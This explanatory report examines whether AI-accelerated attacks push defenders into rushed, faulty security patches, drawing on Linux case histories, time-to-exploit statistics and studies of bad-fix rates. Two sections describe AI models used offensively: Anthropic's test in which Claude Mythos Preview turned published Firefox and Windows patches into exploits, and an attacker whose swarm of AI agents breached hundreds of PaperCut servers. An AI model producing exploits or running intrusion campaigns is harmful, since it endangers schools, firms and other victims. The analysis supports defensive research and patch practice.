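# Rushed security patches: AI-accelerated attacks and the measured record of bad fixes

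## What is a security patch, and how can one fail?

A security patch is a change that software makers issue to remove a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's owner did not allow. Programmers write the fix, which is the change to the code itself. Users install the patch, or update, which contains one or more fixes. There are several steps between writing a fix and installing the patch, and they often involve several organisations and sometimes take many weeks.

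Attackers write exploits, which are programs or inputs that make use of a vulnerability, and a published fix can show them where to look. AI tools now help people find and exploit vulnerabilities. This has raised the worry that defenders, hurrying to keep up, may write, release and install patches that fail to fix the vulnerability or that break something that used to work.

### The life of one vulnerability

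Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices and limits what each user may do. Developers introduced the flaw in 2017 while optimising the kernel's cryptography code, according to UCLA's notice to its computer users, *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). It remained in the code for almost nine years. Vulnerabilities commonly go unfixed for years. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects and estimated that at least a third had been in the code for over three years before anyone fixed them.

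Researchers used an AI tool called Xint Code to find Copy Fail, heise online reported in *Copy Fail*. The flaw let any ordinary user of a machine become root, the administrator with full control. The Linux security team received a private report on 23 March 2026. Private reporting gives developers time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. A vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch exists is called a zero-day.

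The developers committed a fix to the main Linux code on 1 April, nine days after the report. Security fixes tend to be small. In Li and Paxson's sample, the median security fix changed seven lines of code, compared with sixteen for other bug fixes. Even a small fix can be hard to check. Qi, Li and Wang (2026) write in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* that testing should establish that the known exploit no longer works, that the software still does its normal job, and that the fix has introduced no new bugs.

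Few projects publish dates for the testing step. The team behind React, a widely used library for building web interfaces, published them for a vulnerability of the highest possible severity. An outside researcher reported the flaw on 29 November 2025, security staff at Meta confirmed it the next day, and the team had a fix on 1 December. They then validated the fix with hosting companies and other software projects, and released it on 3 December (React, 2025). Validation does not catch everything, as a less severe flaw showed a week later. It allowed denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable. The team verified patches for it and published them on 11 December, but on the same day they found, patched and disclosed a case they had missed (React, 2025).

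Copy Fail got its official identifier, CVE-2026-31431, on 22 April, three weeks after the fix. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability one identifier. The finder or the vendor requests the identifier from a numbering authority, often while the details are still secret. Once the details are public, the entry is added to the catalogue and then to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). There, US government analysts add a summary, links and a severity score from 0 to 10, which was 7.8 for Copy Fail.

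The researchers disclosed the flaw on 29 April. Disclosure usually comes with an advisory, a notice that lists the vulnerable versions and what to install. A working exploit was on the internet within 24 hours, and by 30 April UCLA was relaying reports of attacks. That Friday the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The catalog lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, with deadlines for federal agencies to deal with them. The deadline for Copy Fail was 15 May, according to CyberInsider.

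On disclosure day the fix was four weeks old, but many machines did not have it. It was in kernel versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0, and James (2026) pointed out that evening in *CVE-2026-31431* that nothing older than 6.18 had it. Most people get Linux from a distribution, a packaged version from a supplier such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and distributions often stay on older kernels. The researchers had confirmed the flaw in releases from Ubuntu, Amazon, Red Hat and SUSE, on kernels between 6.12 and 6.18.8. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and a given system installing it.

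Strictly speaking, Copy Fail was an n-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit after its patch is public. For the owner of a server on kernel 6.12, it might not have been much different from a zero-day, since the kernel project had no fixed version of 6.12. Time-to-exploit, a much-quoted measure, is the time from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation, and it is negative when the attack comes first. The result can vary widely with the starting date. For Copy Fail, it was about one day from disclosure, or about four weeks from the fix.

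Such gaps between fix and disclosure are normal in open-source software. Projects put fixes into the shared code at once, where anyone can read them, and send them to users later in a periodic release. Li and Paxson found that developers had fixed over half of the vulnerabilities in their sample more than a week before disclosure. An attacker who watches the code can use that time to work on an exploit while most users have not heard of the problem.

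### Incomplete and regressive fixes

An incomplete fix leaves all or part of the vulnerability open. A patch bypass is a way for an attacker to reach the same vulnerability despite the fix. A regressive fix introduces a new error, whether or not it closes the original hole; Qi and colleagues call such fixes "bug-introducing". "Bad fix" covers both incomplete and regressive fixes, and a single fix can be both. Qi and colleagues describe a Linux example of each, and the developers' messages add detail.

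CVE-2012-0038 was a flaw in XFS, a Linux file system. XFS can store a list of access rights with a file, along with a count of the entries. The kernel read that count from the disk and used it without checking it. A local user could use a false count to corrupt the kernel's memory and crash the machine. On 29 November 2011, Christoph Hellwig (2011, *xfs*) added two lines that rejected any count above a fixed maximum.

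The count on the disk is an unsigned 32-bit integer, which runs from 0 to 4,294,967,295, but the kernel stored it in a signed 32-bit integer, which runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Any count above 2,147,483,647 therefore became negative. The largest possible count became −1, which passed the check because it was below the maximum allowed. Xi Wang (2011), in *xfs*, completed the fix by changing one line so that the variable could not hold a negative number. Qi and colleagues put the delay at 18 days, but the dates in the code repository, 29 November and 16 December, are 17 days apart.

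Meanwhile, the incomplete fix was already on its way to users. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2011), in *xfs*, circulated it for review on 7 December as part of the next update to the 3.0 stable kernel. The completing fix also had to reach users. Andy Whitcroft (2012), in *xfs*, posted it for two older Ubuntu releases on 18 January, a month after Wang's change. Qi and colleagues add that the vulnerability was not yet public when the first fix went in, so the fix could have given attackers a clue to a hole that was still open.

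CVE-2018-7191 was a vulnerability in tun, the part of the kernel that creates virtual network devices for programs such as OpenVPN, which builds private connections over the internet. A local user could crash the kernel by requesting a device with an invalid name. In *tun*, Cong Wang considered rearranging how the kernel sets up these devices but judged that complicated. Wang decided to check the name beforehand instead, which was "quicker and much easier to audit".

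The check relied on an existing function that returns a negative number for an error and zero or a positive number for success. Positive numbers are valid because a program can let the kernel number a new device, and the function then returns the chosen number. Wang's code treated everything except zero as an error. Qi and colleagues write that the fix rejected most valid device names and so created a new denial of service. Julien Gomes's correcting fix in *tun* describes a narrower failure, in which devices relying on automatic numbering stopped working.

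The fault was narrow, but a user soon ran into it. On 28 October 2017, Sander Eikelenboom (2017) reported in *Linux 4.14-rc6 bisected regression tun devices not working anymore in openvpn* that OpenVPN had stopped working on a test version of the kernel, with a "pretty standard" configuration. Eikelenboom traced the failure to the security fix. Removing the fix made OpenVPN work again but also restored the vulnerability. Gomes had written a correction three days earlier, which, like the original fix, changed one line. But the faulty fix was already in the queue for the stable kernels, so David Miller (2017), replying in the same thread, made sure to queue the correction there too. OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-7191* dates the request for an identifier to February 2018 and publication to May 2019, some 19 months after both fixes.

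Testing the XFS check with extreme values would have exposed its gap. The tun fix would have passed any test that only repeated the original crash, but starting a VPN would have revealed the error. Both errors predate any pressure from AI, and competent developers wrote bad fixes long before 2026, so a bad fix in 2026 is not, on its own, evidence of haste.

A second fix doesn't prove that the first was faulty. Developers often have to repeat a fix for each version of a program they maintain. Sometimes they release a stopgap on purpose. For CVE-2023-4226, a flaw in the teaching platform Chamilo, its developers first blocked access to the risky upload folders, then released a full fix 16 days later.

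### Two parties under pressure

The developer who writes and tests a fix and the organisation that installs it can both rush, with different results. A developer who skimps on analysis may introduce an error like the ones in XFS and tun, and everyone who installs the patch gets it. An organisation that rushes the installation gives up the chance to find such an error before it does damage, though it doesn't make the fix itself any worse. It might have found the error by trying the patch on spare machines, by using a staged rollout (updating a small group of machines first and widening the group if nothing breaks), or by waiting for other users, such as Eikelenboom, to report a problem.

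In Linux, the people who write patches have little contact with the people who install them. When people asked in May 2026 why the kernel's security team had not warned distributions about Copy Fail, Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, answered that the team's job is to fix a flaw and merge the fix into the main code as soon as possible. "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over," he wrote. The team makes no announcements. Its work on Copy Fail had ended on 1 April, and for most installers the rush began on 29 April. CISA's deadline then applied to federal agencies, which install patches, and not to the people who write kernel code.

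Distributors take a fix from the kernel project, adapt it to the older versions that their customers run (known as backporting), and test and ship the result, so they can make mistakes of their own. Backporting can also copy flaws into those older versions. Red Hat's *CVE-2012-0038* explains that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 never had the XFS vulnerability because Red Hat had not backported the change that introduced it.

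Commercial vendors often release updates on a regular schedule, which lets customers plan their testing. An update released outside that schedule, called an out-of-band update, puts both the vendor and its customers under pressure.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about rushed patches rests on four premises:

1. Attacks arrive sooner after a vulnerability or its fix becomes public.
2. Defenders respond by cutting the time they spend on analysis and testing.
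3. Less time for analysis and testing yields more bad fixes.
4. Nothing offsets the harm.

If all four claims are true, faster attacks will lead to more broken patches, which will leave users worse off. Someone who accepts that attacks have sped up enormously can still reject this conclusion by denying any of the other three claims.

Records of when attackers first exploited each vulnerability can help show whether attacks have sped up, provided that analysts measure from the same event every year. Researchers can only date attacks that somebody noticed, so better detection could make attackers look faster than before. Even if attackers have sped up, showing that AI is the reason would require further evidence.

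It is harder to tell whether defenders are skipping checks. Elapsed time is a poor guide, since React's four days from report to release could have included a lot of testing or very little, depending on how many people and machines were working. Better evidence would be vendors' accounts of the checks they dropped, or figures on how long organisations try out a patch before installing it widely. The answer may differ between developers and installers. If developers tested as much as before but installers stopped testing, patches would be no worse, but their faults would reach more machines.

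To link haste with bad fixes, researchers would have to compare hurried and unhurried fixes for flaws of similar difficulty. A vendor that ships twice as many fixes at the same failure rate also ships twice as many bad ones, so counting bad fixes is not enough. Emergency fixes might also fail more often because emergencies involve harder flaws or because more people look for a bypass, rather than because of haste. Any comparison over time also needs a baseline, such as Li and Paxson's estimate that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and 5% regressive. Qi and colleagues list "pressure for rapid incident response" among the factors behind vulnerabilities that took several fixes, but they drew that list from reading case records and did not measure how much the pressure matters.

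Testing the claim that nothing offsets the harm means weighing the benefits of early patches and other defences against the damage bad patches do. A patch that arrives early protects people for longer, and even an incomplete one may stop the exploit that attackers currently have. AI might also help developers write and check fixes, as well as helping attackers. Defenders can also rely less on the patch itself. Virtual patching uses something outside the program, such as a filtering rule, to block attacks without changing the program's code. Compartmentalisation divides software or networks into parts with limited rights, so that a flaw in one part does not give access to the rest. Bad patches, however, cause outages and break-ins. Li and Paxson point out that they can also erode users' trust in patching over time, and users who have lost that trust may put off the next patch even when it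 is sound.

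## How much has AI shortened the time from disclosure to attack?

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, publishes the best-known figures on how soon attackers exploit a vulnerability. Its analysts calculate the average number of days from patch to first known attack for the exploited vulnerabilities from a given period. The first two figures below come from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, an entry in a digest of security research. The next two come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from the same site's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

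| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
| --- | --- |
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Most of the fall in the time from disclosure to attack came too early for AI agents to explain it. It also isn't quite right to read the numbers as showing that attackers used to need two months and now strike a week before the patch.

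### Why the average is below zero

The average includes zero-days, each of which counts as a negative number. Of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities from 2023 that Mandiant studied, attackers first exploited 97 before a patch existed and 41 afterwards.

Suppose attackers exploit ten vulnerabilities in a year, four of them 20 days before the patch and six of them 30 days after it. The average time from patch to attack is 10 days. If the next year they exploit seven 20 days before the patch and three 30 days after it, the average falls to −5 days, even though attackers have not become any faster at exploiting a published patch. When the patch comes before the attack, people still have 30 days to install it.

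Installers can act only once a patch exists, and from then the time left before an attack is zero or more, so the −7 days figure doesn't measure how long they have. In 2023, attackers who waited for the patch were most likely to strike within a month of its release. Only two of these n-days went unexploited for more than six months, according to CPO Magazine. Mandiant also dates the first known attack on anyone, and most organisations are not the first victim.

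A few slow cases can greatly raise the average delay. In *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) studied 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant and found that attackers had used 58% of them before a patch existed. Long delays in some of the other cases can explain why the average was still 63 days. In 2019, for example, Mandiant saw the first known attack on a vulnerability that had received its identifier in 2010. In a sample of 60, one nine-year delay adds about 55 days to the average if the analysts include it.

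Medians are steadier than means, and they have fallen less. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, measured the time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Between 2024 and 2025, the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5, while the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Even the drop in the median may overstate the change in attackers' behaviour, because CISA lists a vulnerability only after learning of an attack and may have become quicker at listing them.

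### The fall before AI agents

Mandiant's average time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. Mandiant attributed the drop in 2023 to attackers using more zero-days relative to n-days and exploiting n-days sooner. Better detection may account for some of the extra zero-days.

The number of zero-days has since levelled off. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The later fall from 5 days to −7 therefore probably has another cause. Attackers might be using zero-days for longer before anyone patches them, or the sample might contain fewer slow n-days.

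Very fast attacks on published patches also predate AI agents that can do this work. Metrick and colleagues found two vulnerabilities from 2018 that attackers had exploited within hours of the patch. They also listed nine that attackers appeared to have used within two days of someone publishing exploit code. Rapid7 (2023) examined 50 of the most notable vulnerabilities of 2022 and found that attackers had exploited 56% within a week of disclosure, with a median of one day. Rapid7 picked those 50 because they were notable, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary vulnerabilities, but they do show that some defenders already had only a day or so to respond.

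Mandiant does not attribute its 2025 figure to AI. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) describes attackers using AI to speed up parts of their work, but does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

### Giving AI a published patch

There is more direct evidence for 2026. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic gave its Claude models vulnerabilities that Mozilla and Microsoft had already patched: 18 in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and 21 in the Windows kernel. The models had no internet access and could not see the original finder's demonstration of the flaw. They also lacked the source code for Windows.

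The test had two stages. First, a model had to reproduce the vulnerability by making the unpatched software crash. In the Firefox test, the researchers also checked that the patched version did not crash, which ruled out a different bug as the cause. Then the model had to produce a full exploit that took control instead of just causing a crash. Each model had three attempts per vulnerability at each stage.

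| Model | Firefox: reproduced, of 18 | Firefox: full exploits | Windows: reproduced, of 21 | Windows: full exploits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview reproduced its first Firefox vulnerability in about 12 minutes and finished its first full exploit in just under an hour. All eight Firefox exploits took roughly 12 hours. On Windows, it reproduced all 18 vulnerabilities within six hours for about $2,200, and the eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The older Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced two of the Firefox vulnerabilities and exploited none, which suggests the ability is recent.

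The often-quoted figure of 18 out of 21 counts crashes. An attacker needs a full exploit to control a Windows machine, and Mythos Preview failed to produce one for 13 of the 21 patches. The researchers also ran the Firefox engine outside the full browser and switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. They had prepared the Windows files in advance, which took about two hours of computing. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, the test left out finding targets, delivering an exploit and avoiding detection. Their conclusion that one person with "no specialized expertise" could now exploit a month's patches in an afternoon goes further than the experiment, since specialists built the test environment and Mythos Preview produced no exploit for more than half of the patches.

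Still, the change in speed is very large. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study of real zero-day exploits by RAND, an American research institute, put the median time to write an exploit at 22 days, while Mythos Preview took hours when it succeeded. The comparison is loose because RAND's exploits were for vulnerabilities that had no patch to show where the flaw was, and its median covers only finished exploits. Mythos Preview has no equivalent median because it failed on more than half of the vulnerabilities in each set.

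For historical comparison, Xiao and colleagues write that 16 of the 25 n-days in Mandiant's 2020 analysis took a month or more to exploit, but they appear to have reversed the figures. According to Metrick and colleagues, attackers exploited 12% of the 60 vulnerabilities within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month. That is about 16 of the 25 n-days within a month, and 9 later. Human attackers were already faster than Anthropic's account suggests, so defenders had less time for AI to take away.

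In May 2026, The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* described a similar result from outside a company's test. Himanshu Anand, a security researcher at the internet company Cloudflare, used a language model to help build a working exploit from published security patches for React. It took him half an hour, while such work used to take experienced people days. Anand has more than ten years of experience in security and a record in hacking competitions, so his result shows how much time a specialist can save. It is a single case, with no matching attempt by someone working without AI.

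### Disclosures and attacks in 2026

AI has sped up different steps in different real incidents, and not always the writing of an exploit. With Copy Fail, it sped up discovery, finding the flaw in a scan that took about an hour. The speed of the attacks after disclosure doesn't show how quickly AI could have written an exploit, because attackers could use one already online.

A week after Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed another Linux flaw, Dirty Frag. Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with the Linux distributions to keep the flaw secret while they prepared patches together. The Decoder reports that others who had independently discovered the same class of vulnerability published it within hours. No distribution had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

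Most of the argument about speed concerns the people who have to install a patch once it is out. With Dirty Frag, the people preparing the patches lost almost all of the five days they had planned for adapting and testing a fix.

Independent rediscovery happened before AI too, and one broken embargo does not establish a trend. In another example, Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April, and the vendor replied that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. A staff member who handles such reports told Anand that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, near-identical reports arrive within days. If many honest people find the same flaw at about the same time, a criminal may well find it too, so a vendor can no longer count on having time to fix it before criminals know about it.

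Criminals have also used AI on vulnerabilities that had no patch. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Google's researchers attribute an exploit for a popular system administration tool to a criminal group working with AI. Google and the vendor disclosed the vulnerability before the group could carry out its planned mass attack.

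The clearest case of AI running an attack from start to finish involves PaperCut, software that schools and companies use to manage printing. The company issued an urgent advisory on 27 August 2026. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company was already investigating attacks on customers that day. PaperCut released an emergency patch on 28 August. Researchers at the security company watchTowr found a way around it the same day, and PaperCut released a second emergency patch later that day.

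On 31 August, four days after the advisory, an attacker who probably spoke Russian set AI agents to work on the flaws. GreyNoise, a company that tracks attacks through its own network of sensors, reconstructed what happened:

- The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first break-in at a real organisation in just under four hours.
- The full campaign began the next morning and reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.
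- By the end of 2 September the attacker had broken into at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.
- At 12 of those organisations, the attacker gained full control of the internal network.

Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, which probably reflects who buys PaperCut. The attacker ran hundreds of agents in Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents also did much of the work of finding and attacking real targets, which Anthropic's experiment had left out.

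PaperCut also shows that the time-to-exploit figure is of little use to an organisation deciding when to install a patch. Attackers were using the flaws before any patch existed, so the case would count as a negative number in Mandiant's average. Yet an organisation that installed the second patch over the following weekend was probably safe from the AI-run campaign, which began on the Monday. Organisations that waited a few days longer faced an attacker who could reach hundreds of victims almost at once. Small schools with obscure servers used to have some protection because attackers had limited time, but a campaign like this one removes much of it.

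Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, caused a similar alarm in October. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) reported that AI had discovered the flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. PHP's developers released patches on 21 October. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reported that Amazon, a major cloud provider, had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier but could not determine whether it would have worked on a real system.

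Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) put the number of attempts in the millions, but *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the attackers had "limited success". A week after the patches, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) described an operation by China-linked hackers that compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network with ties to the US government.

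Whoever made the attempt on 17 October cannot have learned of the flaws from the patch. They might have found them independently, perhaps with AI, or heard about them from someone who knew. Whether PHP2Shell counts as a zero-day depends on whether that one attempt could have worked. The surge after 21 October better fits the worry that attackers learn of flaws from published patches, but these accounts don't establish that AI wrote the exploits.

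### How many vulnerabilities do attackers use?

Attackers exploit a small share of disclosed vulnerabilities. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 that had severity scores of 7 or higher and were confirmed as exploited. That was 0.8% of all the vulnerabilities in that range. The count was about double the 71 in 2024, and in 2022 it was seven, less than 0.1%.

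The long-run rise is probably smaller than it appears from those numbers. Rapid7's count of seven for 2022 is strangely low, since its own earlier report listed 28 of that year's 50 most notable vulnerabilities as exploited within a week. The two reports must have used different definitions. Google also counted 78 zero-days in 2024, while Rapid7 counted only 71 exploited high-severity vulnerabilities in total. Counts of confirmed exploitation are minimums, but even if the true share were several times higher, attackers would still be ignoring the great majority of serious vulnerabilities.

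Rapid7's latest figure stops at the end of 2025, before Mythos Preview and the PaperCut campaign, so it cannot show whether easier exploit development has led attackers to use a larger share of vulnerabilities in 2026. That share would be the most important number here, but a full year's count will not exist until 2027 at the earliest.

Older data give a reason to expect a modest change. Of the 2023 vulnerabilities with a published exploit or demonstration, Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72%. Attackers apparently left most of these free exploits unused, so the availability of an exploit that costs $2,000 should not by itself greatly change their behavior.

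Mandiant found that the difficulty of exploitation and the value of the target predicted how soon attacks would come better than publicity or public exploit code did. In the two cases it compared, attackers exploited a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin soon after an exploit appeared, but took far longer to exploit a much harder one in Fortinet's security software, despite immediate attention. AI could shorten the delay for difficult flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview reproduced 13 of them, although it turned only one of those rated "unlikely" into a full exploit. With agents that also choose targets and run the attack, as in the PaperCut campaign, attackers could find it worthwhile to use vulnerabilities they once thought took too much effort.

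Many security specialists expect the situation to get much worse. The Zero Day Clock, a website by the security executive Sergej Epp, tracks time-to-exploit and collects their statements. Stefano Zanero, a professor at the Politecnico di Milano, writes there that "break then patch" is no longer viable. Brett Cumming, a corporate security chief, expects AI to reduce the time available for repairs to zero. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* quotes the site's average time-to-exploit of under 20 hours, but warns that the figure might not be so relevant. In the same article, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares what may be coming with Log4j, a flaw in a widely used program component that set off a worldwide emergency in 2021. Mogull thinks there could be several emergencies on that scale every month, or even every week, but adds that "we just don't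 know yet".

People who warn about AI-accelerated attacks mostly want defenders to move faster. Anand tells vendors to start on a critical fix as soon as a report arrives, and administrators to install patches immediately instead of waiting for the monthly maintenance window. Xiao and colleagues write that monthly releases and staged rollouts lasting several weeks rest on assumptions that no longer hold. However, staged rollouts also let installers find out that a fix breaks something before it reaches every machine. If attackers use about one in 125 serious vulnerabilities, an organisation that drops staged rollouts for every patch risks a bad fix far more often than it avoids an attack. It can escape this trade-off only if it can predict which vulnerabilities attackers will use, and AI may be making that harder.

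## How often have security fixes failed, and why?

About one security fix in ten was bad, according to the best available estimate, which covers open-source software up to 2016. Other studies give figures from under 3% to over 25%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Several of the most quoted percentages are for bugs of every kind, not just vulnerabilities.

### The estimate of one in ten

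If developers had to fix a vulnerability twice, the first fix may have been bad. Li and Paxson looked for such cases among 3,094 CVEs in 682 open-source projects. For 11.5% of the CVEs, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) linked to more than one commit, or recorded change to a project's code. Because the database's analysts seldom return to an entry after publishing it, Li and Paxson also searched each project's history for commits whose descriptions mentioned the CVE number or the identifier of the first fix. That raised the share to 22%, or 682 CVEs (coincidentally also the number of projects).

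Li and Paxson set aside 242 of these CVEs because developers had made every change within 24 hours, which they treated as a single fix split into pieces. That left 440. Later commits can also be harmless, since developers go back to add tests or tidy the code, so Li and Paxson read a random sample of 50 of the 440. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and regressive in 17, including four in which it was both, for a total of 39 bad fixes. The other 11 CVEs had only harmless follow-ups.

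The 440 CVEs are 14.2% of the original 3,094, so multiplying each share of the sample by 0.142 gives an estimate for the whole set.

| First fix was | In the sample of 50 | Estimated share of all 3,094 CVEs | Range allowing for sampling error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete | 26 (52%) | 7.4% | 5.5–9.3% |
| Regressive | 17 (34%) | 4.8% | 3.2–6.8% |
| Either or both | 39 (78%) | 11.1% | 9.2–12.4% |

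The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because 50 cases is a small sample. The true share of incomplete fixes among the 440 could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 65%. Adding the first two rows gives 12%, a figure other researchers have quoted, but this double-counts fixes that failed in both ways.

Sampling error could make the estimate too high or too low, but most of the other known problems make it too low. Li and Paxson could find a second fix only if its author had mentioned the CVE or the first fix. They collected their data in December 2016, when there had been little time to discover faults in that year's fixes. The 24-hour rule can also exclude real failures that developers repair right away, as React's developers did with the case they missed. The estimate also leaves out incomplete fixes that nobody has noticed yet.

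In the sample, the median time to the follow-up was 181.5 days for incomplete fixes and 33 days for regressive ones. These medians rest on only 26 and 17 cases, and leaving out the quickest repairs makes them longer. Still, the difference makes sense, because a regressive fix breaks something people use, as when Eikelenboom's VPN stopped working, and they complain. An incomplete fix seems fine until somebody looks for a way around it, so users who installed the typical one spent about half a year believing they were safe. The XFS developers completed their fix in under three weeks, much faster than the median.

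### Why a bigger count gives a lower rate

Qi and colleagues collected a much larger set of 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches, published up to May 2025, and found 1,646 with more than one patch. Three researchers independently classified all 1,646, so there is no sampling error, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 641 incomplete fixes (2.6% of the 25,113) and 119 regressive ones (0.5%), far below Li and Paxson's 7% and 5%.

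The main reason is that Qi and colleagues counted only the patches that the NVD lists and labels as patches. They did not search the projects' own histories, a step that had nearly doubled Li and Paxson's count of CVEs with several commits. The missing patches also tend to be later repairs, because someone who writes a database entry a week after the first fix cannot list a repair that developers will make six months later.

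The delays in the two studies fit this explanation. Qi and colleagues give the time from first patch to last for 518 of their incomplete fixes. Developers completed 336 of them, or 65%, within a day, and only 37 took more than 30 days. The database therefore mostly records quick repairs, which Li and Paxson set aside, so the two studies largely counted different events.

Applying the 24-hour rule to both studies widens the gap between their rates. If the cases without dates resemble the others, about 225 of the 641 incomplete fixes and 60 of the 119 regressive fixes took more than a day to correct. The rates then fall to 0.9% and 0.2%, roughly an eighth and a twentieth of Li and Paxson's. The gap may be larger for regressive fixes because the second patch repairs a new bug unrelated to the original vulnerability, so people have little reason to add it to the CVE's entry. The entry for the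 tun flaw does list both patches, but it appeared about 19 months after developers wrote them.

The database also contains errors. About 6% of the multi-patch entries list patches unrelated to the fix, such as a change to a project's introductory page. A user pointed out that the entry for a flaw in Vim, a text editor, listed the wrong patch. The developer replied that he cared about fixing problems but didn't "care much about the bookkeeping", and the wrong patch stayed in the entry.

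Changes in CVE numbering rules can also make bad fixes harder to count. Qi and colleagues found no case after 2020 in which the first patch introduced a new vulnerability, but they note that this change coincided with stricter rules on when a flaw must get its own CVE number. Under such rules, the faulty patch and its repair end up in separate entries, so a search for CVEs with several patches no longer finds them.

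Qi and colleagues' figures are best read as a minimum for fixes that needed another patch. But they may overstate the harm, because a developer who completes a fix within hours may do so before any user has installed the incomplete version.

### Running known attacks against patched software

Researchers can also test patches directly instead of relying on records of later repairs. Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) did this in *x.js* for npm, the public collection from which programmers download ready-made JavaScript code. For each vulnerability, they ran a working demonstration of the attack against the version recorded as patched.

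They had patches for 947 vulnerabilities, but 41 of the patched versions would not install or were no longer available. Of the 906 patches they could test, 812 stopped the already known attack and 94 (10.4%) did not. This rate is a little above Li and Paxson's estimate for incomplete fixes, even though the method and the software are quite different.

Some of the 94 failures may be clerical errors, in which the developers fixed the flaw but the advisory names the wrong version. Users who installed the version listed as safe would still be exposed. Afonso and colleagues then tried the attacks on the latest version of each package, which every advisory listed as safe. The attack still worked on two packages, one with more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other with more than 500,000.

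The test covers only four types of flaw, all involving an attacker's input that reaches a sensitive operation, and it cannot detect regressions. It tries only the recorded attack, so it can pass a fix that leaves other ways to exploit the flaw. For example, the incomplete XFS fix would have passed if the recorded attack had used a moderately large count. The true share of incomplete fixes among these packages could therefore be above 10%, or below it if many of the advisories are wrong.

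### Fixes for ordinary bugs

Long before anyone studied security fixes separately, people had found that bug fixes often fail. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post for programmers, quotes a rule of thumb from software measurement specialist Capers Jones that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and that the share has exceeded 20% in very complex, badly structured programs.

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs that came up after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. They judged at least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes to be incorrect, counting only mistakes that had affected users. They put the share at 39% for concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. According to the blog post, almost half of the mistakes were serious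 enough to cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

Li and Paxson decline to conclude from the 11% figure that security fixes are safer than other fixes, because their method misses an unknown number of failures. The two studies also covered very different software. Security fixes may still be safer, since they tend to be smaller and an earlier study that Li and Paxson cite found that larger changes were more likely to need another fix.

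Another well-known figure, 9%, comes from *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (2010), by Gu, Barr and colleagues. They looked for bugs that developers had marked as fixed and later reopened, and read the comments (such as "Oops, missed one code path") to see whether a bad fix was the reason. Among the 31,201 bugs recorded by the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, they found 1,977 bad fixes and 830 duplicate reports of them, together 9% of the total.

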